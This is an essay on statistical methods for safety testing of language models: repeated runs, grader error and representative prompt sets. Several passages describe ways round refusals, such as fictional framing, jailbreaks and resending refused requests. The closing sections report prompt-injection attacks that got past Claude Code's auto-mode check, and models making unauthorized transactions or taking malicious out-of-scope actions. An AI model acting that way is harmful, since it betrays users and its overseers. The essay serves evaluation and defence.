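Suppose one developer sends a model 1,000 different harmful requests, once each, and another sends 100 different requests, ten times each. Neither sees a failure. If every run counts as an independent trial, both can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate θ. But the second developer has tried only a tenth as many requests. If each distinct request counts as one trial, the second developer's bound is about 3 percent, three times the failure rate that a 99 percent refusal claim allows.

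### Two sources of variation

Results vary partly because prompts differ in difficulty. A model might refuse a plain request for malware every time, but answer half the time when the same request is part of a story about a hacker. Results also vary between runs of the same prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model in principle always picks the most probable next word.

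Running a prompt again averages out the randomness in the model's responses but gives no information about prompts outside the test. If every prompt had the same failure rate, rerunning an old prompt would be as informative as trying a new one, and 100 prompts run ten times each would amount to 1,000 trials. If each prompt either always failed or never failed, one run would show which, and the other nine would add nothing.

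Both bounds are correct, but they apply to different claims. The 0.3 percent bound applies to the average failure rate across the 100 prompts tested. If that average were higher, 1,000 clean runs would have had less than a 5 percent chance, however the failures were spread among the prompts. For the larger pool of requests from which the developer drew the prompts, only the 3 percent bound holds without further assumptions, and a claim of 99 percent refusal on harmful requests in general is about that pool. Neither bound applies to any single prompt. Ten clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent on that prompt.

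### Effective sample size

Pollsters have the same problem when they interview ten people in one village instead of one person in each of ten villages. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* credits the usual correction to Kish, who published it in 1965. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. With m runs of every prompt, it is

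1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ (rho), the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. When failures are rare, ρ is also roughly the chance that a prompt that has just failed will fail again on the next run.

The *effective sample size* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. For 100 prompts run ten times each with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent trials.

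| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper bound on θ with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.63% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 | 2.69% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.95% |

Each additional run of the same prompt adds less information than the one before. The total never exceeds that of 1/ρ independent trials, so at ρ = 0.5 a million runs of one prompt provide no more information than running two new prompts once each.

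Clustering also widens ordinary error bars. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a refusal rate of 84.3 percent in Anthropic's coding test, based on 610 runs of 61 prompts. The 95 percent margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points if all the runs are treated as independent, but 6.8 points if runs of the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.5.

Researchers have measured ρ for other tasks and found it high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompt templates. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary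 for estimating performance on the same 99 problems.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar result for models that judge the same item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

A developer cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary between prompts or between runs of the same prompt. The developer must take ρ from other evidence or count each prompt only once, however many times it was run.

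### A failure rate for each prompt

The design effect reduces the differences between prompts to one number. A *hierarchical model* describes them in full. It has three levels:

1. A common distribution, such as Beta(a, b), describes how failure rates vary across the pool of possible prompts.
2. Each prompt i in the test has its own failure rate θᵢ, drawn from that distribution.
3. Each run of prompt i fails with probability θᵢ, independently of the other runs once θᵢ is fixed.

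The claimed 99 percent refusal rate is now the mean of the common distribution, θ = a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Runs of the same prompt are exchangeable with each other but not with runs of a different prompt.

If failure rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.01, 0.99) distribution, θ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.5. About 93 percent of prompts fail less than once in 1,000 runs on average, while about 0.7 percent fail more than half the time. The model fails in 1 percent of trials overall, but almost all the failures come from a few prompts.

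In a real test the tester doesn't know a and b. She can choose the values that make the observed pattern of failures most probable, or put a prior on them and update it. Either way, results on all the prompts help estimate the common distribution, which improves the estimate for each prompt. With the values above, the estimated failure rate of a prompt is (0.01 + failures)/(1 + runs). Ten runs with no failures give 0.09 percent, and one failure in ten runs gives 9.2 percent.

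### An average that hides the worst prompt

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, November 2025) is an earlier version of the paper by Kher and colleagues discussed above. It gives every prompt its own failure rate but leaves out the common distribution. It then combines the separate posteriors into a posterior for any summary of interest, such as the average rate, the number of prompts whose rate exceeds some threshold, or the rate of the worst prompt.

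The 2025 version compares two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, one of its two data sets. On average, the grader chose GPT-4o mini's answer about 52 percent of the time, close to an even split, but for about 23 of the questions it chose that model's answer at least 75 percent of the time. The revised version adds household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and questions that require web searches and other tools (GAIA).

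The other data set in the original paper is JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests. When GPT-4o mini always chose the most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. The researchers then ran every request 50 times at temperature 1.0. Their best estimate was that the model would refuse only 94 of the requests more than 95 percent of the time, so it did not reliably refuse about four of the requests it had refused in the first test. At least one request almost never got a refusal.

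An average refusal rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts. If a model always answers one harmful prompt in a set of 100 and always refuses the other 99, a claimed refusal rate of 99 percent is exactly right for the set, but anyone who sends that one prompt gets the harmful answer every time.

Leaving out the common distribution is reasonable for finding the worst prompt, but it distorts the average. Longjohn and colleagues give each JailbreakBench prompt a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, as if the results on the other 99 had no bearing on it. If all 100 prompts passed ten runs each, the estimated failure rate would be 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, for every prompt and therefore for the average. Despite 1,000 runs without a failure, the method would assign practically no probability to the claim that the model refuses these prompts at least 99 percent of the time. Even after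 5,000 clean runs, 50 per prompt, the estimated average would still be 0.98 percent. A hierarchical model avoids this because it uses the clean results on all 100 prompts as evidence that low failure rates are common.

### Studies of repeated refusals

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a single run of a prompt gives a misleading result. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. (The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.) Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A grader labeled the responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

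Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5 percent of the time. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the single run was itself one of the 20. When the temperature was fixed and single runs were compared with five runs instead, agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

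Instability varied widely between types of request. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the requests for copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Some of the changes in label came from the grader's inconsistency, and many were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

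The models' outputs varied between runs even at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18 percent. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the graphics processors caused the variation.

Larsen's conclusion that testing each prompt once is not enough holds for labeling individual prompts, but a single run of each is enough to estimate the *average* failure rate without bias. Some prompts will look safer than they are and others more dangerous, and these errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

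Two papers by Keita Broadwater appear to challenge this. One, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), adapts the repeated stress tests that engineers use on electronics. The method sends the same prompts up to 100 times and counts failures. In a calibration run on Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, about 5.5 percent of responses failed at temperature zero, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0.

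Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports the same three percentages for the same model, and the same design for the main comparison of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. The two papers almost certainly report one study, so their matching results are not a replication. The size of the main prompt set differs between them, at about 90 prompts in one and about 225 in the other. The fuller paper describes five prompts in each of 18 categories, which makes 90.

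The 5.5 percent also includes responses with no harmful content. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, along with any response to a harmful request that did not explicitly refuse. In the main comparison at temperature zero, Gemma's failure rate was 19.5 percent by this standard but 5.4 percent when only harmful content counted. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 7.8 to 1.3 percent under the same change, mostly because 6 percent of its responses were gibberish.

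Each of those rates comes from 9,000 runs of only 90 prompts. With ρ = 0.5 and 100 runs per prompt, the design effect is 50.5, so the runs provide about as much information as 178 independent trials. Broadwater acknowledges that if responses are correlated, estimates that assume independence would understate the uncertainty.

The conference paper concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates risk, but some other difference between the two tests must account for most of the gap in Gemma's scores. With three runs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on a scale that gives half a point for a response that neither refuses nor gives harmful content. The 9,000 runs, which had a 19.5 percent failure rate, would average about 0.88 on that scale. Three runs of the same prompts at the same temperature should also average close to 0.88.

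In a much larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) distinguish the average failure rate from the number of prompts that can fail. They sent 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each.

| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
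| Average failure rate | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Running each prompt thirty times as often barely changed the average, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had passed all five runs, 790 failed at least once in the longer test. These additional failures matter to developers who want to find and fix weak spots, and to anyone worried about users who resend a refused request until it works.

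These figures also allow a check on the hierarchical model. A beta distribution chosen to match Qwen's five-run results has ρ of about 0.63 and predicts that about 1,460 prompts will fail at least once in 150 runs, close to the actual 1,554. For Gemma, ρ comes out at about 0.48, but the predicted number is about 210, well short of 290. The beta distribution seems to allow for too few prompts that fail very rarely, although occasional grading errors could produce the same pattern. Both estimates of ρ suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable working value for refusals by small models at low temperatures. (The study used 0.2.)

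### New prompts or more runs

If new prompts cost nothing to write, the best way to estimate the failure rate for the pool is to run each prompt once. The variance of the average over N prompts with R runs each is

(B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, but more runs per prompt shrink only W. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14 percent compared with a single run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches similar advice for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance there, so its method adds questions first and turns to alternative wordings only when the questions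 run out.

Good prompts can be expensive, however, especially if an expert has to write and check each one. The best number of runs per prompt is then, according to Zhou and colleagues,

R = √((W/B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a run))

With ρ = 0.5, W and B are equal. If a prompt costs $20 and generating and grading a response costs 5 cents, the best number of runs per prompt is √400 = 20.

The same trade-off applies to a zero-failure test. If failure rates follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5, a 99 percent claim at the 95 percent level needs the following:

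| Runs per prompt | Clean prompts needed | Total runs | Cost at the prices above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | about $6,000 |
| 10 | 103 | 1,030 | about $2,100 |
| 100 | 58 | 5,800 | about $1,450 |

The number of prompts that repetition saves depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on ρ. If about 2 percent of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, θ is still 0.01 and ρ is still 0.5 at the limit of the claim, but a test with ten runs per prompt needs 150 prompts instead of 103. Calculating from the design effect, which ignores the shape, gives 165. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, repetition saves nothing and the developer needs 299 prompts however often each one runs. A developer who can't justify an assumption about the distribution should therefore use 299 prompts.

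The prompts also have to differ enough to count as separate tests. Broadwater and Broadwater found that prompts resembling known failures were themselves much more likely to fail. Twenty paraphrases of one request may therefore be closer to twenty runs of one prompt than to twenty different prompts.

When a claim concerns a fixed set of prompts, repeating those prompts is more useful than adding new ones, since the claim doesn't cover any others. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of responses between covering more of a benchmark's tasks and repeating some of them, and use disagreements between repeats to calculate the remaining error. With 1,100 responses on a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent.

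Finding prompts that fail only occasionally also requires repeated runs, and testers can choose which prompts to rerun. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Retesting the top 10 percent found 25 percent of Qwen's hidden failures and 19 percent of Gemma's, compared with about 10 percent expected from a random tenth. Because this method deliberately selects prompts that are more likely to fail, their failure rate can't support a claim about the average.

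Before each run, Longjohn and colleagues use the results so far to choose the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty. This saved 84 percent of the runs in identifying which JailbreakBench prompts the model refused more than half the time. It saved none when the threshold was 95 percent, because the model refused nearly every prompt almost every time and the expected reduction in uncertainty differed little from one prompt to another.

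A developer who runs every prompt once can learn something about ρ by rerunning the prompts that failed. Suppose five prompts in 1,000 fail, and the developer reruns each one 20 times. If about half of the 100 extra runs fail, ρ is about 0.5. If hardly any fail, the original failures were mostly chance events that could have happened on many other prompts. The developer should exclude the extra runs from the estimate of θ, because they cover only prompts that had already failed.

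## Errors by the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader labels every response correctly. In most refusal tests the grader is another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a failure by passing a response that gave harmful help, or raise a false alarm by flagging a safe response.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches. Its *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. The flagged responses are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms, so in the long run

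observed failure rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

With a grader that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, a perfect model would still have a measured failure rate of 0.5 percent, all of it false alarms. A model with θ = 0.01, the highest failure rate that a 99 percent claim allows, would have a measured rate of about 1.3 percent.

Solving the equation for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease screening:

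θ = (observed failure rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same grader, an observed failure rate of 0.8 percent means a true rate of 0.003/0.795, or about 0.4 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models.

With this grader, the raw rate overstates θ when θ is below about 2.4 percent, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and understates it when θ is higher. It therefore makes the difference between good and bad models look smaller than it is.

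The correction can also give an impossible answer. An observed rate of 0.3 percent would put θ at −0.25 percent. Unless a negative estimate is due to chance, it means the assumed error rates don't fit the data, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Researchers often report zero instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8 percent to compare reviews of scientific papers, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2 percent.

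### Longer zero-failure tests

Missed failures make a zero-failure test easier to pass, so the test has to be longer. If the grader catches 80 percent of failures and raises no false alarms, it flags a model with θ = 0.01 in only 0.8 percent of trials. Solving 0.992ⁿ = 0.05 gives 373 trials, compared with 299 for a perfect grader. If the grader misses half the failures, the test needs 598 trials.

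The tester also has to know the grader's sensitivity. If the grader caught 16 of 20 known failures, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from 56 to 94 percent, and a cautious tester who used the lower end would need 531 trials. If it caught 80 of 100, the lower end is 71 percent and the tester would need 422 trials.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the grader's specificity is 0.995, a perfect model has only a 15 percent chance of getting through 373 trials without a flag. The simplest remedy is for a person to reread every flagged response, which takes little time when there are few of them. The failures the grader missed are harder to find because they are among the thousands of responses it passed.

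### How often graders are wrong

Published error rates on safety data are often far worse than those in the example. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals by audio-language models, people checked 500 of the grader's labels. The grader caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 86 percent. At that specificity, a model that gave only safe responses would appear to fail nearly 14 percent of tests.

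In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found that the grader had missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent, but this is 26 divided by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply about 195 real violations, so the grader missed about 13 percent of them and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the safe responses. The paper treats its measured attack success rates as lower bounds because of the misses. With these error rates, that holds only for models that fail more than half the time. For a model that rarely fails, false alarms would outnumber misses.

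These specificities come from samples with many unsafe and borderline responses, and a grader can have much higher specificity on plain refusals. Anthropic's grader flagged only 0.47 percent of Fable 5.1's responses on claude.ai, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.47 percent of the safe ones.

Many papers report only how often the grader agreed with people, which is a poor measure of how well it detects rare failures. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, human reviewers agreed with more than 87 percent of the grader's labels. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, a grader that passes every response agrees with a perfect human reader 99 percent of the time, yet it detects none of the failures and so has zero sensitivity.

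A grader's errors also depend on the subject and the language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes and partner bodies tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with a third model as the grader. The grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The most common reason was that the grader accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

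Jailbreaks make grading even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with more than 6,000 human labels on responses to harmful requests, most of them sent with a jailbreak. The graders did only slightly better than chance, and combining their verdicts didn't fix this, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. However, people labeled only responses that another automated grader had flagged, so the sample was unusually hard and can't show how many failures that grader missed.

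### Deliberately conservative grading

Anthropic used "deliberately conservative" grading for Fable 5.1, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer failures, which lowers the published harmless response rate. Whether a flag is a false alarm depends on the definition of failure, and someone with a looser standard would call many of the flagged responses about drugs safe.

Anthropic's account of these tests doesn't give the grader's sensitivity or specificity, so a reader can't correct the published rates. The formula still puts limits on them:

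- On claude.ai, the observed failure rate was 0.47 percent. Even if none of those flags were false alarms, θ would exceed 0.01 only if the grader caught fewer than 47 percent of real failures.
- On the API, the observed rate was 5.33 percent. For θ to be 0.01 or less, more than four in five of the flags would have to be false alarms.

The 99 percent claim for these prompts therefore holds on claude.ai even with a fairly poor grader, but for the API it would hold only with an extremely strict one.

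Conservative grading suits a claim of "at least 99 percent", because false alarms can only make the claim harder to support. It is less suitable for comparing models. A more lenient grader would probably have found a smaller gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API, since most of that gap came from the drug requests. The choice of grader can matter as much as its instructions. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the grader Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini made this mistake far less often, but its grades also matched human grades less often.

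### Why grading more prompts does not help

Grading more prompts makes the observed failure rate more precise, but it provides no information about the grader's error rates. Those have to come from responses that people have also labeled. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, writing p for the observed failure rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)²

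Here n is the number of responses that the grader alone has labeled, m₁ is the number of known failures used to measure sensitivity, and m₀ is the number of known safe responses used to measure specificity. As n grows, only the first term shrinks. When θ is near 0.01, θ² is about 0.0001 and (1 − θ)² is about 0.98, so most of the remaining uncertainty usually comes from specificity.

Their example is an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of specificity came from 32 people known to be uninfected, so even testing a million participants would have reduced the standard error only to about 3.3 points.

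The same thing happens with refusals. Suppose a grader with a known sensitivity of 0.80 flags exactly 1 percent of an unlimited number of responses. If its specificity is 0.995, θ is 0.63 percent. The next table shows the range for θ when the tester estimates the specificity from human-labeled safe responses, using a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval.

| Safe responses labeled by people | False alarms among them | Range for θ |
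|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0% to 1.23% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0% to 1.05% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 0.33% to 0.85% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.49% to 0.75% |

Even with 1,000 labeled safe responses, the range extends past 1 percent. An early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem with almost the same error rates. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the antibody test had an estimated sensitivity of 81.8 percent and specificity of 99.5 percent. One reanalysis could narrow the share of people who had been infected only to between 0 and 2.1 percent.

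*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several standard intervals for the corrected rate treat sensitivity and specificity as known. These intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty in both values.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty into a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. They calculate the failure rate the grader would be expected to report for a model exactly at the limit. For the example grader and a claimed refusal rate of 99 percent, this is about 1.3 percent. They then set the passing threshold below that rate to allow for chance in the test and in the estimates of the grader's error rates. With 10,000 graded responses, 100 known failures and 1,000 known safe responses, the threshold is about 0.88 percent. Grading an unlimited number of responses would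 raise it only to about 0.93 percent.

Their method relies on a normal approximation, and they caution that it may lose precision when failures are rare. Their simulations used a limit of 25 percent, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works at 1 percent.

### How many responses people must read

A random subsample labeled by people can measure both kinds of error, but it has to be large when failures are rare. If θ is 0.01, a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 failures, which is barely enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity. People labeled 3,000 responses for *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages. At the same failure rate, a sample of that size would include only about 30 failures.

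Anyone who has people read that many random responses could instead count the failures directly. If 299 randomly chosen responses contain none, they support the claim at the 95 percent level without an automated grader. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than a human count using the same number of labels. When θ is 0.01, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 99 percent for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even if it can grade unlimited responses. The example grader falls just short of this. At θ = 0.004, its corrected estimate has more than twice the variance of the human count.

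*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it according to whether the grader flagged more or fewer responses there than in the full test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a refined version was more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the grader was poor. For the example grader at θ = 0.01, the best weighting of the adjustment would roughly halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

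A tester could also collect known failures from a weaker or jailbroken model, where they are common. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models' responses. Fiedler shows that they can differ greatly between models. On biology questions from a knowledge test, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A grader that catches blatant failures by a jailbroken model may still miss a response that gives a warning and then harmful help.

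If the goal is only to support a 99 percent claim, people can read all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 10,000 responses, and people confirm that 50 are real failures, or 0.5 percent of the total. The claim then holds only if missed failures make up at most another 0.5 percent. If we treat the confirmed failure rate as exact, finding no failures in 598 randomly chosen passed responses would be enough at the 95 percent level. People would read about 700 responses in total.

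Human graders make mistakes too. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had an agreement score of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. If human graders miss a fifth of the failures, they also need to read 373 responses instead of 299.

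## Whether the tested requests resemble those in use

More trials make an estimate of the failure rate θ more precise, but only for the kind of request tested. If users send a different mix of requests, the error this causes is as large after 300,000 trials as after 300.

### One case, several probabilities

Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, describes a man named Jones who carries the malaria parasite but has also inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent, which gives strong protection against malaria. Hempel supposes that 90 percent of people with the parasite develop malaria, and that 95 percent of people with that gene stay well, whether or not they have the parasite. Jones therefore has a 90 percent chance of malaria if he is described only as someone with the parasite, but a 5 percent chance if the description also includes the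 gene.

Hempel had proposed the *requirement of maximal specificity* in 1965 to settle such conflicts. Roughly, a probability can explain what happened to Jones only if it stays the same when we add whatever else we know about him. The 90 percent figure doesn't meet this condition, because it changes when we add the gene.

The philosopher Gerald Massey objected that the 1965 version required knowing an unreasonable number of probabilities. A harmful request may be in Hindi, concern drugs, be 40 words long and arrive on a Tuesday, and no developer has measured the refusal rate for every combination of such facts. Hempel's 1968 revision is limited to descriptions for which a probability is known.

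Adding detail can lower a probability and then raise it again. Hempel constructs a case in which the probability is 0.95 in a broad group, 0.1 in a narrower group within it, and 0.95 in a still narrower one. A model's refusal rate could follow this pattern if it refused 95 percent of drug requests, 10 percent of those framed as fiction, and 95 percent of the fictional ones when a system prompt warned it about stories.

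Hempel's requirement is about explaining events, and in 1968 he withdrew his earlier suggestion that it could also roughly replace the requirement of total evidence. Hans Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest *reference class* with reliable statistics, is more suitable for forecasting whether a model will refuse the next request. For a refusal rate, the reference class is the description of the requests, model version and settings that the rate applies to.

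Statistics for a narrow class of requests are usually less reliable. Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If the test had about 7,300 trials, as its margin of error may imply, and they were spread evenly, each combination would have about 65. With 65 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.5 percent. To support a 99 percent claim for every combination, Anthropic would need 299 clean trials in each, or 33,488 in all.

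The rates for different classes can differ greatly. Fable 5.1's observed failure rate was about 11 times as high on the API as on claude.ai, where a system prompt applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested on workplace tasks designed to induce mistakes. The model made unauthorized transactions 38.0 percent of the time, but 7.4 percent of the time when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

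A small change in wording can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model took malicious actions outside the scope of the task in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

Hempel also says that a description can have a rate only if it fits a kind of event that could in principle happen any number of times. "A harmful coding request sent through the API" qualifies, but "one of the 610 responses in Anthropic's coding test" does not, because it only picks out items on a finite list. To turn the share of failures on that list into a rate, the developer has to decide what kind of request the prompts represent, which can't be determined from the results. A set of 300 English malware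 prompts could represent English malware requests, all malware requests, or all harmful requests.

### Mixtures of easy and hard requests

Suppose a model responds harmlessly to 99.5 percent of ordinary harmful requests but only 80 percent of hard ones, such as those that disguise their purpose. If 5 percent of the harmful requests are hard, the overall rate is

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.5%

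No user faces that rate, because someone who sends ordinary requests gets harmful help one time in 200, compared with one time in five for someone who sends hard ones. Hard requests are 5% of the total but produce about two thirds of the failures.

Now suppose only 1 percent of the test prompts are hard. The failure rate in the test is then about 0.7 percent, so 10,000 trials would usually support a 99 percent claim. With a million trials, the measured rate would be within about 0.02 percentage points of 0.7 percent, but the failure rate in use would still be about 1.5 percent.

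The mix can also change which of two models looks safer. Model A below is the one just described. Model B fails on 1 percent of ordinary requests and 5 percent of hard ones.

| Share of requests that are hard | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| 5% | 1.48% | 1.20% |
| 10% | 2.45% | 1.40% |

Model A is better when fewer than about 3.2 percent of the requests are hard, and Model B is better otherwise. Model A meets the 99 percent claim only if fewer than about 2.6 percent are hard.

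A developer can greatly reduce this problem by publishing a separate rate for each kind of request. A reader can then calculate the overall rate in another setting by multiplying each rate by that kind's share of requests there and adding the results. But the reader has to know those shares, and they can change after release. If word spreads that fictional framing gets around refusals, the share of hard requests will rise, and so will the overall failure rate, even though the model is the same.

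### Seventy-two scenarios and one outside researcher

Claude Code is a program from Anthropic that uses a language model to write code and run commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", an automatic check reviews the model's actions and blocks dangerous ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page.

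Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate for each model is about 0.4 percent if every run counts as an independent trial, and about 4 percent if each scenario counts once. The 4 percent bound is safer for a claim about new scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other.

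The test was also a weak trial of the automatic check. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and with the check off they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, at 19.03 percent with full access to the computer and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's own automatic review on.

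On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that one version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that another succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. Rehberger noted that these were small samples and not a general success rate. The 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for three successes in five runs is 15 to 95 percent, but even the lower end is far above the 4 percent bound from the commissioned test.

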